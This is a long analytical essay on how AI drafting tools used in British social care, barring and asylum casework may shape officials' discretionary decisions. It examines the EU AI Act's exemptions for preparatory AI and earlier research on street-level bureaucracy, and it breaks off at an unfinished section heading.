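# How AI drafting assistance influences discretionary decisions in public casework

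## Public casework and the AI tools that draft for it

In public casework, officials assess people one at a time and decide what the state will do for them or require of them. Caseworkers include social workers, benefits officers and asylum decision-makers. Much of their job is writing visit notes, summaries of medical reports, memos to managers and letters giving reasons for decisions. Since about 2024, public agencies, notably British councils, have been giving caseworkers AI software that produces first drafts of these texts. Because the official still makes the decision, many AI rules treat the software as low risk.

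### What caseworkers decide

In England, a council that assesses an older person under the Care Act 2014 has to judge, among other things, whether that person's difficulties with washing, eating or getting about have a significant impact on their wellbeing. No statute specifies how many hours of home care should follow from the answer. Assessors for the Personal Independence Payment, Britain's main disability benefit, award points for a fixed set of activities, but they have to judge whether the claimant can do each one safely, repeatedly, in a reasonable time and to an acceptable standard, and people disagree about what is acceptable. Before a child goes on a child protection plan, a meeting of social workers and other professionals must conclude that the child is suffering significant harm or is likely to. An asylum decision-maker must decide whether someone has a "well-founded fear of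 being persecuted", a phrase from the 1951 Refugee Convention, often with little evidence except that person's own account.

Lawmakers mostly leave this wording loose on purpose. A rule that fixed care hours by age and diagnosis would be easy to apply, but it would give a woman whose daughter lives next door the same hours as one who knows nobody in town. Discretion is an official's freedom to choose among lawful outcomes by judging the particular case. Two competent social workers could assess the same woman and lawfully reach different decisions, one awarding ten hours a week and the other fourteen. Some agencies use the word themselves. The Disclosure and Barring Service, which decides whom to bar from working with children or vulnerable adults, describes a "discretionary barring decision-making process" in its *DBS referrals guide*.

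An official with that much latitude depends heavily on how the case arrives, and most cases arrive as text.

### One case and its documents

Suppose an 81-year-old woman comes home from hospital after a fall and asks her council for help. Newcastle City Council's description of its procedure, published in December 2025, shows where AI would be used in her case.

A social worker visits and, if the woman agrees, records the conversation on a council device. If she objects, the social worker takes notes by hand. The recording goes to Magic Notes, a product of the British company Beam, where one AI model transcribes it. A large language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to produce more text, then writes a summary. Each council has its own template for these summaries, according to Nesta's *How does the public feel about social workers using AI?*, so the council has chosen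 the headings before the visit.

The social worker who was in the room reads this draft first. Newcastle requires her to check it against the transcript and correct errors and omissions before pasting it into the council's case-management system, where it becomes the official case note. Its later readers, such as a colleague covering her leave, were not in the room. In practice, use of the software varies. Parker (2026), in *Scribe and prejudice?*, which draws on an Ada Lovelace Institute study, reports that some social workers use it only for transcripts, while others use its summaries too.

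The next document is the memo, which in adult care means a written assessment and a proposed plan. AI can draft much of this as well. The memo usually goes to a manager or a funding panel that has never met the woman and will not listen to the recording. The manager decides on the hours. Newcastle says the tool's outputs "inform" care planning and assessments, and that staff remain responsible for every decision. The council must then give the woman its reasons in writing, and whoever writes that letter, with or without an AI assistant, works largely from the memo.

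If she disputes the result, she can complain to the council and then to an ombudsman; a benefits or asylum claimant would go to a tribunal. The reviewer works from the file. In Newcastle, Beam deletes recordings, transcripts and summaries after at most 120 days, while the council keeps the final record for much longer. A reviewer who opens the file after that may find only the edited note, unless the social worker also copied the transcript into the file.

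The Disclosure and Barring Service uses AI early in its casework. *An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children* (Illingworth, 2026), drawing on the service's own published record, describes software that reads the evidence submitted with a referral and produces a summary citing the documents. The summary is added automatically when a caseworker first opens the case. The caseworker must still review the evidence and decide whether to take the case further. The service sends anyone it is minded to bar a letter with the information against them, and they have eight weeks to reply.

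The next stage is an appeal to the Upper Tribunal. Under the Safeguarding Vulnerable Groups Act 2006, a person can appeal against a mistake of law or fact, but whether barring them was appropriate counts as neither. The tribunal therefore largely leaves that discretionary judgement alone and examines what the service took to be true, which makes the written file especially important. In *AA v Disclosure and Barring Service* (2025), a case that began before the summary tool existed, the judge found mistakes of both law and fact and sent the decision back for the service to make again.

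### How far the tools have spread

AI note-taking is now common in British local government. Fenning (2026), in *AI in Local Government*, reviewed 101 published case studies and interviewed 35 people, and found that note-taking, transcription and translation were the most common uses of AI. Seventeen of the case studies were in social care. Fenning also cites two surveys in which the share of responding councils neither using nor exploring AI fell from 15% in early 2024 to 5% a year later. Only a third of councils answered the later survey, the Local Government Association's *State of the sector* (2025), and councils with something to report were probably more likely to reply.

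Over half of England's local authorities use large language models to support social workers, according to the LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women’s health needs in social care* (2025). One tool, Magic Notes, had reached 85 councils when Community Care published *AI tool improves direct work in adult social care despite accuracy concerns*, and Nesta counted more than 100 councils piloting it.

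None of these figures gives the share of caseworkers who use the tools, or the share of cases in which they are used. The closest evidence is a spring 2025 survey in Social Work England's *The emerging use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in social work*. Of 155 social workers, 40% had used AI at their employer's direction, and 24% had used generative AI (the kind that writes text) without that direction. The sample is small, but the second figure suggests that a count of official contracts would miss a good deal of this use.

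Volumes are easier to find for single agencies. Newcastle's contract covers up to 6,000 hours of recorded conversation a year. The barring service's triage team of about 16 people handles roughly 1,200 referrals a month and is to use the summary tool for all of them. The Home Office gave asylum caseworkers an AI tool for searching policy in July 2025 and one for summarising interviews in April 2026, according to *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026). Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* reports that campaigners found both tools in use in every asylum decision.

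Social workers outside Britain also use AI. The US National Association of Social Workers (NASW) published *AI Use is Rising Among Social Workers and Their Clients* (2026), and doctors in several countries write up consultations with the same kind of software, which they call a digital scribe.

### Why agencies adopt them

Paperwork is a burden for social workers. In a British Association of Social Workers survey reported in Research in Practice's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in case recording* (2025), 350 social workers said they spent 29 hours of a 45-hour week on computer work or paperwork and 11 on face-to-face contact with families.

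Demand is rising too. Fenning notes that requests for council-funded care were 8% higher in 2023/24 than four years before, while core funding per person had fallen by 18% in real terms since 2010. The Local Government Association's *Kingston Council* case study also describes rising demand for adult care as the background to a pilot of Magic Notes.

Ministers promise that staff will spend the time saved with the people they support. In the Department of Health and Social Care's *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026), they cite a pilot in Swindon that cut administrative time by 63% and the time to write up an assessment from four hours to one and a half. Social workers often say something similar. In Somerset Council's *Somerset social workers save time on admin thanks to AI tool*, one called the change "liberating" because she could attend to the client while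 the software took notes.

In Swindon's figures, the assessment conversation also shrank, from 90 minutes to 30, which the department lists as a saving. It may be one if typing slowed the old conversations. But it means an hour less with the person being assessed, and the press release does not give the number of extra visits that would make up for it.

Saving money is the less advertised motive for using AI drafting tools. In April 2026, Fenning found no evidence that AI had affected the number of council jobs. Eichler (2026) reported in *Worcestershire council eyes AI as 22 social care roles face axe* that by November the council was considering an AI tool as it cut 22 social care posts. In Nesta's earlier public discussions, one participant, thinking as a manager, said of staff with time freed by AI, "I would give them an extra 5 cases." Extra cases would matter for the low-risk view,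 which relies on officials having time to check what the software has written.

### Drafting, advising and deciding

It helps to separate what the software does from what happens to its output.

Drafting assistance is AI that writes text for a case file without anyone asking it for an outcome. Newcastle's case notes are an example.

A decision aid gives the official a score, a flag or a recommendation. The Local Government Association's survey lists software that assigns a person to a treatment pathway in adult social care. This software is a decision aid if a caseworker sees the suggested pathway before choosing one.

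An automated decision takes effect without an official judging the case. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to issue fraud findings against claimants and demand money from them, in many cases with no human involvement.

The drafted memo about the woman of 81 might end with the words "needs appear to be met", even though nobody asked the software for a recommendation. The sentence might be a fair summary of what she said, since a neighbour brings her shopping and her daughter helps her bathe. But under the Care Act a council need not meet needs that a carer is already meeting, so to the manager who reads it, the sentence comes very close to recommending zero hours. The tool is meant to help with drafting, but that one line makes it a decision aid for the manager, and the next memo may not contain such a line.

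Some drafting tools also make what would ordinarily be called recommendations. According to Community Care, Magic Notes produces "suggested actions" along with its transcript and summary, using prompts that the council has agreed.

### The argument against the low-risk view

Three terms from psychology recur in disputes about these tools. Framing is the effect that the selection, order or wording of information has on a judgment when the facts stay the same. For example, "manages the stairs with a rail" and "cannot climb the stairs without a rail" can describe the same woman. Anchoring is the pull of a first number or assessment on a later judgment. An official who starts from a draft plan of ten hours may settle on eleven when they would have chosen fourteen starting from a blank form. Automation bias is following a machine's output despite available evidence that it is wrong, such as accepting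 a note that records no falls when the transcript mentions one. Unlike automation bias, framing and anchoring can occur even when every sentence in the draft is true.

The case against treating drafting assistance as low risk rests on four premises.

1. Presentation moves officials' judgments. The same facts, in a different order or in different words, lead to different decisions.
2. AI drafts present cases in systematic ways. Their habits of selection and wording repeat across thousands of files, whereas the quirks of individual caseworkers differ from one desk to the next.
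3. Checking does not undo this. An official who corrects every mistake in a draft still sees the case through the draft's selection of facts.
4. Risk tiers do not count it. A risk tier is a legal category that sets an AI system's duties by the risk that lawmakers attach to its use, and some laws, among them the EU's AI Act, put certain kinds of preparatory work outside the high-risk tier.

If all four hold, lightly regulated software is shifting decisions about care, benefits and asylum, and the official's signature hides this. If checking removes the influence, the low-risk label is defensible even though drafts slant cases. If the influence is tiny, lawmakers may reasonably ignore it.

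The low-risk view also rightly compares AI drafts with the notes they would replace. A tired social worker typing from memory produces notes with a slant of their own. Parker, who wants much tighter testing of these tools, accepts that, used responsibly, they may produce notes as good as a stretched social worker's, or better. In Nesta's sessions, groups that included people receiving care were more likely to question the accuracy of handwritten notes. Critics therefore need evidence that AI drafts tilt decisions in a consistent direction that human notes do not, or that they make a tilt harder for the next reader to notice.

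## How risk tiers separate preparing a case from deciding it

The EU's AI Act has an explicit exemption for AI that only prepares a decision, so it helps show what a risk tier includes and leaves out. The Act does not govern an English council using Magic Notes on its own residents, but a company selling the same product to a Dutch municipality would have to work out how the Act applies.

The European Commission's *AI Act*, a plain-language guide to the law, describes four levels of risk. The law bans nine practices, including social scoring. High-risk systems are legal, but their suppliers and users have duties that include risk assessment and human oversight. Most AI is classed as limited or minimal risk, with light duties or none.

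### Into the high-risk tier and out again

Article 6 of the Act determines which systems are high-risk. It covers AI in regulated products such as machinery, which rarely applies to casework, and the uses in Annex III, a closed list spanning eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice. Point 5(a) covers AI that public authorities use to evaluate whether someone is eligible for essential benefits and services, or to grant, cut or reclaim them. Point 7(c) covers AI that helps examine applications for asylum, visas and residence permits. Point 8(a) covers AI that helps judges interpret facts and law, or apply the law to the facts.

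The 81-year-old woman's home care would come under point 5(a) if she lived in the EU. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which explain Article 6 with worked examples, include long-term care among the essential services. Evaluating eligibility includes working out how much of a service a person should get, so point 5(a) would also cover setting her weekly hours.

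A system falls under Annex III if its provider, the company that develops it, intends it for a listed use. The European Commission looks for that intention in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. If a provider presents a general-purpose chatbot as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently rule out high-risk uses, the Commission treats those uses as intended. A line in the terms of service is not enough to exclude them. So a caseworker in the EU who pastes notes into a general chatbot on her own initiative might be using a high-risk system, while the purpose-built summariser her employer bought is exempt. The distinction makes some sense because the general chatbot will also answer questions such as "should I refuse this claim?"

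The purpose-built tool escapes through Article 6(3), which lets a provider exempt a system on the Annex III list if any one of four conditions holds:

- (a) The system performs a narrow procedural task, such as turning scanned letters into searchable text or spotting duplicate documents.
- (b) It improves the result of work that a person has already completed, for instance by correcting the grammar of a finished asylum decision.
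- (c) It looks for patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review. A tool that spots anomalies in a teacher's grading is an example.
- (d) It performs a preparatory task before an assessment, such as indexing, searching or linking files.

The reason for these conditions, given in Recital 53, is that a system meeting one of them typically has no material influence on a decision, meaning no impact on "the substance, and thereby the outcome, of decision-making". (Recitals are the numbered paragraphs at the front of an EU law that give its reasons, and courts use them to interpret the articles.) For preparatory tasks, the recital adds that the possible impact on the assessment to follow must be "very low".

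It isn't obvious how this test fits with the four conditions. According to the European Commission, a provider whose system meets one condition need not separately assess whether the system poses a significant risk, and the exemption stands even though certain risks might remain. But the Commission also wants the conditions read in light of the requirement that the system not materially influence the outcome. A summariser that can fairly be described as "preparatory" is exempt under the first statement, but under the second that description no longer fits if the summary affects the result. Much of the trouble with summaries comes from the Commission holding both positions.

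A system that profiles people cannot be exempt. The Act adopts the EU data protection law definition of profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate something personal about someone, such as their health, reliability or behaviour.

The provider decides for itself whether its system qualifies for the exemption. Before putting the system on the market, it has to document the intended purpose, why the system falls under Annex III, which condition it meets and why it does no profiling, and register the system in an EU database. Nobody approves the assessment in advance. National market surveillance authorities, the regulators that enforce the Act, can later request the assessment, order the provider to comply with the high-risk rules, and fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid those rules. While the exemption lasts, neither the provider nor the agency using the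 system has any of the Act's high-risk duties.

### The dates, and whether the draft is final

The high-risk duties do not apply to any casework tool yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. Lawmakers signed it on 8 July, and it took effect later that month. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Lawmakers said they postponed the duties because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the bodies that oversee compliance. The European standards organisations had missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and, according to the European Parliament Research timeline, had published one standard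 by October 2026.

Agencies have more time for tools they already use. In May, before the Omnibus was final, the European Commission said that older systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

The Commission's guidelines on Article 6 were also late. The legal deadline was 2 February 2026 (datalawgy, *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*), but the Commission published its draft on 19 May and consulted on it until 23 July.

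The classification guidelines still seemed to be in draft in late November 2026. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), dated 24 November, covered a new draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessments that some users of high-risk systems must complete, but did not mention final classification guidelines. One issue of a fortnightly newsletter is not conclusive evidence. Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, reported that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026 and to reflect the consultation feedback in it, so any reply to critics should come then. The final guidelines will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard thinks national regulators will probably follow them.

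### Which drafts are exempt

The draft includes three examples of drafting assistance that closely resemble the tools caseworkers now use, and the European Commission would exempt all three.

In one of the Commission's examples, a caseworker uses AI summaries of medical reports "as the basis for their decision" on healthcare benefits. The Commission accepts that the system falls under point 5(a) but exempts it because the software only summarises and the caseworker must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding.

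In another example, software transcribes and summarizes a conversation between a caseworker and a claimant, and the caseworker uses the summary to decide eligibility. This is exempt to the extent that the caseworker took part in the conversation and can check the summary, which makes the summary a "supporting but not decisive element". Newcastle's procedure is nearly the same until the social worker passes on the memo.

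In the remaining example, on asylum, a system may transcribe interviews, translate the transcripts or produce "neutral summaries for the file". It loses the exemption if it advises on next steps, suggests an outcome, adds something the applicant did not say, assesses credibility, or links the applicant's account to the legal test.

The European Commission describes two chatbots for caseworkers that fall on either side of the high-risk line. One answers factual questions about an applicant, such as their age, and is exempt. The other answers legal questions about the particular application. It is high-risk because its answers materially influence the decision, even though the caseworker remains responsible for it. A tool that only points the caseworker to general legal provisions and internal guidelines could count as preparatory, since it does not analyse the case.

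In courts, a system that studies the facts and submissions and then drafts a judgment, or just the reasoning, is also high-risk. So is one that drafts small claims decisions from templates and structured data. The Commission considers its output too close to the decision for any exemption to apply.

The common factor is whether the AI evaluates the case. It may give a caseworker information, including information the decision depends on, as long as it offers no view on what that information means for the outcome.

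### The case for drawing the line there

The European Commission tells providers to read the conditions for exemption from the high-risk tier narrowly, because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. In asylum cases, it counts help at early stages, such as analysing what an applicant said in an interview, as help with the decision itself. A system stays in the high-risk tier if it uses the material of a live case to flag inconsistencies, rank issues by priority or recommend next steps. A system that produces a specific recommendation or evaluation of the case can't count as preparatory.

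Splitting a product into harmless modules does not exempt it either, because the European Commission assesses linked modules as one system if their joint outputs materially influence a decision. It applies the same rule to AI agents that act together. The Home Office, for example, has two tools for asylum caseworkers, one that searches policy and one that summarises interviews. Under the draft, two separate tools like these might each be exempt. A single assistant that matched the interview against the policy would not be exempt, and neither would the summariser inside it.

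Magic Notes might not qualify for the exemption, because it produces "suggested actions" along with its summaries. In the asylum example, a summariser that advises on next steps does not qualify. If regulators read the welfare examples the same way, and if the suggestions bear on what a person should receive, the whole product would be high-risk, including its summaries, with serious consequences for a very popular kind of software.

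Human involvement does not affect whether a use of AI falls under Annex III. The type and degree of involvement can help show that a task is procedural or preparatory, but the European Commission has made clear that a provider can't lower the risk tier simply by adding a human to the process. The Commission has therefore already partly accepted the critics' complaint that the official's signature hides the software's influence.

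While the consultation was open, the law firm Osborne Clarke warned in *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) that the Article 6(3) exemptions, usually called the filter, could be narrower than many providers anticipate. Criticism from businesses and their advisers pushes towards wider exemptions, so the Commission could hardly satisfy both the providers and the critics of drafting tools.

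The strongest argument for basing risk tiers on the type of output may be practical. A provider has to classify its product before selling it. At that point it can know whether the software produces recommendations, but not how much its summaries will influence officials' decisions in agencies with their own templates and workloads. Providers can apply a rule based on output type, and regulators can check compliance. If everything that shaped an official's understanding of a case counted as high-risk, translation software would count, and perhaps the search box too, leaving regulators less time for the systems that score claimants for fraud.

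### Selection and omission

Under condition (a), the European Commission allows an exempt system to scan visa documents, index them and file them in fixed folders. The system may not filter out or hide any of them, or label material "useful" or "less useful", because sorting evidence by its value affects the assessment. An exempt tool that organises asylum files under headings such as "medical records" may not rank papers by importance or omit any item. One that extracts travel data from a phone must present all the location data without prioritising any of it.

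If AI cuts 40 pages of medical reports down to one, it has in effect sorted every sentence by usefulness and hidden the less useful ones. Labeling those sentences "less useful" would be milder, because the caseworker would still see them.

Ranking the documents in a visa file disqualifies a tool from exemption, even though the official can still open every document. The Commission therefore can't justify exempting summaries just because the reports stay in the file and the caseworker has to go back to them. It could argue that summaries are preparatory tasks under condition (d), which doesn't ban sorting by usefulness. That argument works for asylum summaries, which the Commission exempts under (d) alone, but not for the two welfare summaries, which it also exempts under (a), the condition that contains the ban.

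The Commission's asylum example doesn't define "neutral". Under that example, a summariser loses its exemption only if it adds something: advice, an outcome, an invented detail, a credibility assessment or a link to the legal test. None of these conditions concerns what a summary leaves out, so software could drop a two-day detention that the applicant mentioned only once and still meet them all.

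Even the rule on additions is hard to apply, because language models sometimes include things in a summary that nobody said. If a single invented detail ended the exemption, probably no summariser built on a language model would stay exempt for long. Since the tier depends on what the provider intends, occasional inventions more likely leave the exemption intact. In that case, the rule would mostly limit how providers describe their products.

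An example about visa forms raises another difficulty. The European Commission explains that a tool that checks forms for missing fields is procedural, not preparatory, because it does not "prepare or structure substantive content for the examination". This implies that preparatory tools do structure substantive content. Yet under Recital 53 an exempt system must have no impact on the substance of the decision. Both can be true only if a summariser can arrange the substance of a case for an official without affecting the substance of what the official decides. The low-risk view therefore depends on an empirical claim about how people read.

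The Commission's factual chatbot example suggests that it means something unusual by "material influence". The Commission accepts that the caseworker's decision depends on the chatbot's answers. If a benefit starts at 67 and the chatbot gives too high an age, the caseworker will refuse a valid claim unless she catches the mistake. The chatbot is still exempt because it reports facts without evaluating them and the caseworker must review what it reports. In the welfare examples, then, "material influence" is closer to "evaluative influence", and a summary can strongly affect a decision without having any evaluative influence.

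The European Commission is more cautious about courts than about benefits casework. A system that only transcribes hearings falls outside point 8(a), but that conclusion "could be different" if AI also summarises the transcripts or selects the key arguments. Software that does much the same with a benefits interview is exempt. The two positions don't flatly contradict each other, because a court summariser that fell under point 8(a) could still seek an exemption, and the Commission would regard a tool as preparatory if it only extracted and grouped relevant facts from legal claims. Still, the Commission seems more concerned about selection when the reader is a judge. It is hard to see why, since a judge usually has two parties ready to point out what the summary missed, while a benefits caseworker may have nobody.

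### An exemption that relies on review

Both welfare summaries are exempt partly because a caseworker reviews the source. This is consistent with the rule that human involvement alone never lowers the tier, because review is necessary for the exemption but not sufficient. The legal chatbot also has a responsible human but is still high-risk.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but neither the provider nor the agency has any of the Act's high-risk duties for an exempt system. The European Commission exempts the medical summariser on the ground that the caseworker "must review" the reports, yet the exemption removes the Act's requirement that the agency oversee the system. The duty to review must therefore come from elsewhere, such as data protection law, national administrative law or the agency's own policy. The provider can write it into the instructions,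 but can't make a caseworker with a full list of cases follow them.

The examples also assume that the same person prepares and decides a case. In the interview example, the caseworker hears the claimant, reads the summary and makes the decision. A manager who sets home care hours from a memo did not hear the conversation, so they cannot check the summary against their own memory of it. By the Commission's reasoning, the exemption should be weaker for that manager, but the example does not cover this situation.

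The asylum example has no such condition. It does not require the decision-maker to have conducted the interview or to read the transcript. Yet the European Commission says asylum is in Annex III because a wrong refusal can cause severe and sometimes irreversible harm. It is strange that the safeguard is weaker there than for healthcare benefit claims.

A caseworker must review the "relevant information" in the medical reports, and one obvious way to find it is to look at what the summary mentions. She would catch a misquoted dosage that way, but she would be much less likely to notice a diagnosis the summary omitted. The Commission's examples assume that review works and cite no evidence for it.

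### Whether a summary can be a profile

Under the profiling exception, if summarising a person's case is profiling, no exemption is available, however narrow or preparatory the task.

A care summary easily meets two parts of the definition, because software processes the data automatically and a woman's account of her falls and her bathing is personal data about her health. The third part is harder to meet, because the processing must be intended to evaluate something personal about her. The European Commission says that an evaluation always involves some prediction, assessment or judgement, and that simply classifying people by age, sex or height is not necessarily profiling. A sentence such as "She says she washes without help" only reports her account, but "She is coping well at home" is an assessment of her health.

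On that reading, a plain summary probably isn't profiling. The Commission presumably agrees, or it could not exempt its three summarisers. But a drafted assessment might be profiling. If a council's template has a heading for risk of self-neglect, with a choice of low, medium or high, and the AI fills it in, the software is placing a person in a category based on her characteristics and behaviour, which is close to the Commission's description of profiling. The same product might be exempt with one template and high-risk with another. Since councils choose their templates, the provider's self-assessment could be wrong by the time the software is in use.

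The Commission's examples of the profiling test cover the risk assessment of goods at customs and a tool that evaluates recruiters, but not a summary of a person. A worked example on case notes in the final version would resolve much of the uncertainty about such summaries.

### Child protection

Child protection is not one of the eight areas in Annex III, and it fits badly into any of them. Point 5(a) covers services that people apply for or receive and that they need to participate fully in society or to improve their standard of living. The European Commission lists childcare, housing support and social assistance among them. Families do not apply for child protection plans, and many would refuse one if they could. Support that comes with a plan, such as a nursery place, might count as a service, but the finding that a child is likely to suffer significant harm is hard to describe as a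 decision about eligibility.

Two other entries in Annex III might cover some of this work. One covers tools that police forces, or bodies acting for them, use to assess whether someone is at risk of becoming a victim of crime, and a system shared between police and social services could fall under it. The other, point 8(a), covers tools used by bodies acting on behalf of a court. In the European Commission's draft, those bodies can include social services when a court commissions a report from them and the work stays under the court's control. An AI tool for drafting such a report could be high-risk. A tool for drafting the visit notes that social workers wrote months earlier would not be, even though much of the report might come from those notes, because no court had asked for them.

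Unlike the provider of an exempt tool, the provider of a tool outside Annex III doesn't have to write an assessment or register the system. If child protection does fall outside Annex III, the provider of a summariser, or even of a decision aid that scored children's risk for a council, could be free of both duties. The Commission is due to review the annex's list of uses every year and can add to it through a delegated act, a power the Act gives it to amend certain parts of the law.

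## How the written file shaped discretion before AI

Research on front-line officials, most of it older than any AI drafting tool, suggests that they do much of the judging while preparing a case. They decide which calls to return, what to ask on a visit and what to leave out of the note. By the time someone formally decides the case, there may be only one sensible answer left. The European Commission's draft guidelines, by contrast, treat preparing a case and judging it as separate jobs.

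### Policy made at the front desk

Academics call these officials street-level bureaucrats, a term from the American political scientist Michael Lipsky. His *Toward a Theory of Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1969) used it for public employees who deal with citizens all day, work fairly independently and can greatly affect people's lives. The paper is about police officers, teachers and lower-court judges, but much of it also applies to a benefits office. Staff have too little time and information, and some people threaten them or challenge their authority. The public also expects them to treat everyone alike while judging each case on its merits. Staff cope by sorting people into types and handling each type by routine. Lower-court judges, with tens of thousands of cases a year to get through in big cities, set bail and passed sentence knowing little about the defendant.

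In *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, Lipsky (1980) argued that officials' routines and coping devices "effectively become the public policies they carry out". Suppose a council promises to assess anyone who appears to need care, but its overstretched intake team always leaves callers who live with relatives until last. In practice, that is the council's policy for those callers, although no councillor voted for it.

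Lipsky argues that tighter rules don't eliminate discretion, because some situations are too complicated for instructions and the public wants officials to notice unusual cases. Adding rules can even increase discretion. American welfare regulations were so long, and changed so often, that staff could only apply them selectively.

In one of Lipsky's examples, officials used paperwork to preserve their discretion. In December 1968 the Boston Housing Authority, under federal pressure to racially integrate its housing projects, told staff to offer applicants places only in the three projects with the most vacancies. Many employees disliked the rule and wanted to keep favouring elderly, poor white tenants. They told those applicants how to get their forms treated as emergencies. Other people's files went missing, and some project managers didn't report vacancies to the central office. Staff had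 so many applications to process that proper controls were impractical, and the reform failed.

The other example comes from the Veterans Administration, which for years barred its hospitals from treating former soldiers as outpatients. The rule made an exception for people who needed tests before an expected admission. Doctors put patients on the pre-admission list, treated them and seldom admitted them. When the agency finally allowed outpatient care, the list at one hospital fell from 122 patients to 73 in five months, and 51 patients moved straight to the new programme. Until then, the files had made the list look like a queue for beds.

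Officials also ration by deciding who deserves help. *Cops, Teachers, Counselors* (Maynard-Moody and Musheno, 2003) collects stories from police officers, teachers and vocational rehabilitation counsellors. The workers described judging what sort of person they were dealing with, then stretching the rules for people they thought worthy and enforcing them strictly for others. They seldom presented themselves as applying policy.

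The political theorist Bernardo Zacka worked as a receptionist at an anti-poverty agency and wrote about it in *When the State Meets the Street* (2017). He describes three moral stances that staff tend to fall into under pressure. Some become indifferent and process people efficiently without much feeling. Others become enforcers, who look for cheats, or caregivers, who put their effort into a few clients. The job needs a bit of each, and Zacka worries about officials who have only one left. An enforcer and a caregiver would probably write up the same interview differently. The enforcer might dwell on an unexplained £200 in a bank statement, and the caregiver on the eviction letter.

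### Whether computers took the discretion away

Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, argued that Lipsky's front-line officials were disappearing as large agencies computerized their work, and had already vanished from some. Their main examples were Dutch student grants and traffic fines. Software matched the records, applied the rule and sent the letter, and the key people were now the system analysts and software designers. A designer still had to decide what counts as living away from home, for instance, but did so once, in code, for every student in the country.

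This works when a law breaks down into yes-or-no tests on data that the agency already holds. It is much harder with a phrase like "significant impact on wellbeing". Evans and Harris argued in *Street-Level Bureaucracy, Social Work and the (Exaggerated) Death of Discretion* that more rules do not automatically mean more control over social workers and may create more discretion, since someone has to decide which rule fits the case.

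Surveys of children's social workers in two countries suggest that management matters at least as much as technology to social workers' discretion. In *New Public Management and Practitioner Autonomy in Children's Services*, Welsh social workers said managers expected them to follow rules and checked that they did, and they were more likely to spend their time at a screen. Norwegian social workers, who also have computers, had more freedom to design help for a particular family and were more often out working with children. These are workers' own reports from a single point in time, so they can't show what caused the difference.

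Lipsky's theory also leaves out senior managers. *Street-Level Bureaucracy, Management and the Corrupted World of Service*, which draws on interviews and other qualitative research, argues that they exercise plenty of discretion themselves, and that their choices help create the confusion and shortages that front-line staff have to cope with. Managers also use discretion when they choose the headings for a council's AI summaries, because the headings determine what every social worker's notes will be about.

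### Forms, and how staff got round them

In the 2000s, English children's services introduced the Common Assessment Framework, a standard form for teachers, health visitors and anyone else who worked with children. Its backers hoped it would get help to families earlier and give the professions a common language. In *The Descriptive Tyranny of the Common Assessment Framework*, White, Hall and Peckover (2008) studied the demands the form made on how professionals described and interpreted a child's situation. They found that professionals made strategic and moral decisions about whether, when and how to fill it in. These decisions depended partly on how confident the professionals felt about child welfare and on what they thought others could hold them responsible for.

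A few years later Nethercott (2013), in *Understanding the Use of the Common Assessment Framework*, interviewed 41 professionals in four authorities in south-east England. The authorities had turned the form into the way to refer a family for services, so staff saw it as a referral tool rather than an assessment. Experienced professionals found creative ways through the process. The study is small, and Nethercott doesn't generalise from it. Still, the change of purpose probably changed what staff wrote. Someone filling in a form to find out what a child needs can write that things are mostly fine, but not if the form has to get the family past a threshold.

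The most detailed evidence comes from the Integrated Children's System, a national design for the software that social workers used to record their work with children. The software took them through a fixed sequence of steps and left a trail for auditors. Staff had one day to decide what to do about a referral and seven days to finish an initial assessment, which included seeing the child. In *The Chiasmus of Design*, Wastell, White and Broadhurst report on fieldwork that began in 2007 with 15 teams in five English and Welsh authorities. They spent about 240 days observing the teams and analysing what they saw, and held 60 interviews and 10 focus groups.

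Much of what the researchers saw resembled what Lipsky had described. In all but one area, far more referrals arrived than the teams could handle. Staff treated anonymous referrals as malicious. They routinely closed cases about children over 13, reasoning that these children had lived with the problem for a long time and must be resilient. One area answered a family's first and second domestic violence reports with a letter and visited only after the third. A team leader with 50 new contacts to clear by the end of the day told the researchers, "we are looking to close cases not open them".

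The form ran to about ten pages and had more than twenty free-text boxes. In all five areas, staff had independently developed the same shortcut, which they called "front and back-ing". They described the referral at the front, gave the outcome at the back and left out the pages in between, which were about the child. The system also required a separate record for each child in a family. One social worker, when expecting to close a case, wrote about "the children" so that the same text could go in every record. The software locked entries after 24 hours, and few people asked for special permission just to improve the wording. The researchers read 65 children's records in one area and found it very hard to form a picture of any child from them.

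One question on the form was "has the child been seen?" A manager told a social worker that she could put yes if a teacher had seen the child, as long as she made that clear. The social worker was unimpressed and said, "I bet the teacher saw Victoria Climbie as well". Victoria Climbié was eight when her carers killed her in London in 2000, after several agencies had missed chances to protect her. The manager's answer would have been accurate, but it would have let the assessment go through without any social worker meeting the child.

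Some workarounds protected children. Staff would falsely log an assessment as complete to meet the deadline, but keep the case open to find out more. Wastell, White and colleagues (2010), in *Children's services in the iron cage of performance management*, found that the system had clearly reduced social workers' discretion, and that many responded by following the letter of the rules without believing in them. They called this "Švejkism", after the soldier in Jaroslav Hašek's comic novel who undermines the army by following its orders.

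Wastell, White and Broadhurst admit that their tone is deliberately polemical, and they concentrated on teams under heavy pressure. Teams with fewer referrals and better resources relied much less on risky shortcuts. The researchers could not show that the form changed the outcome for any particular child. Their closest evidence was a common pattern in the open cases, where a child had been through several initial assessments, each more serious than the last, before the authority took the case on.

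### How a neutral note reaches a verdict

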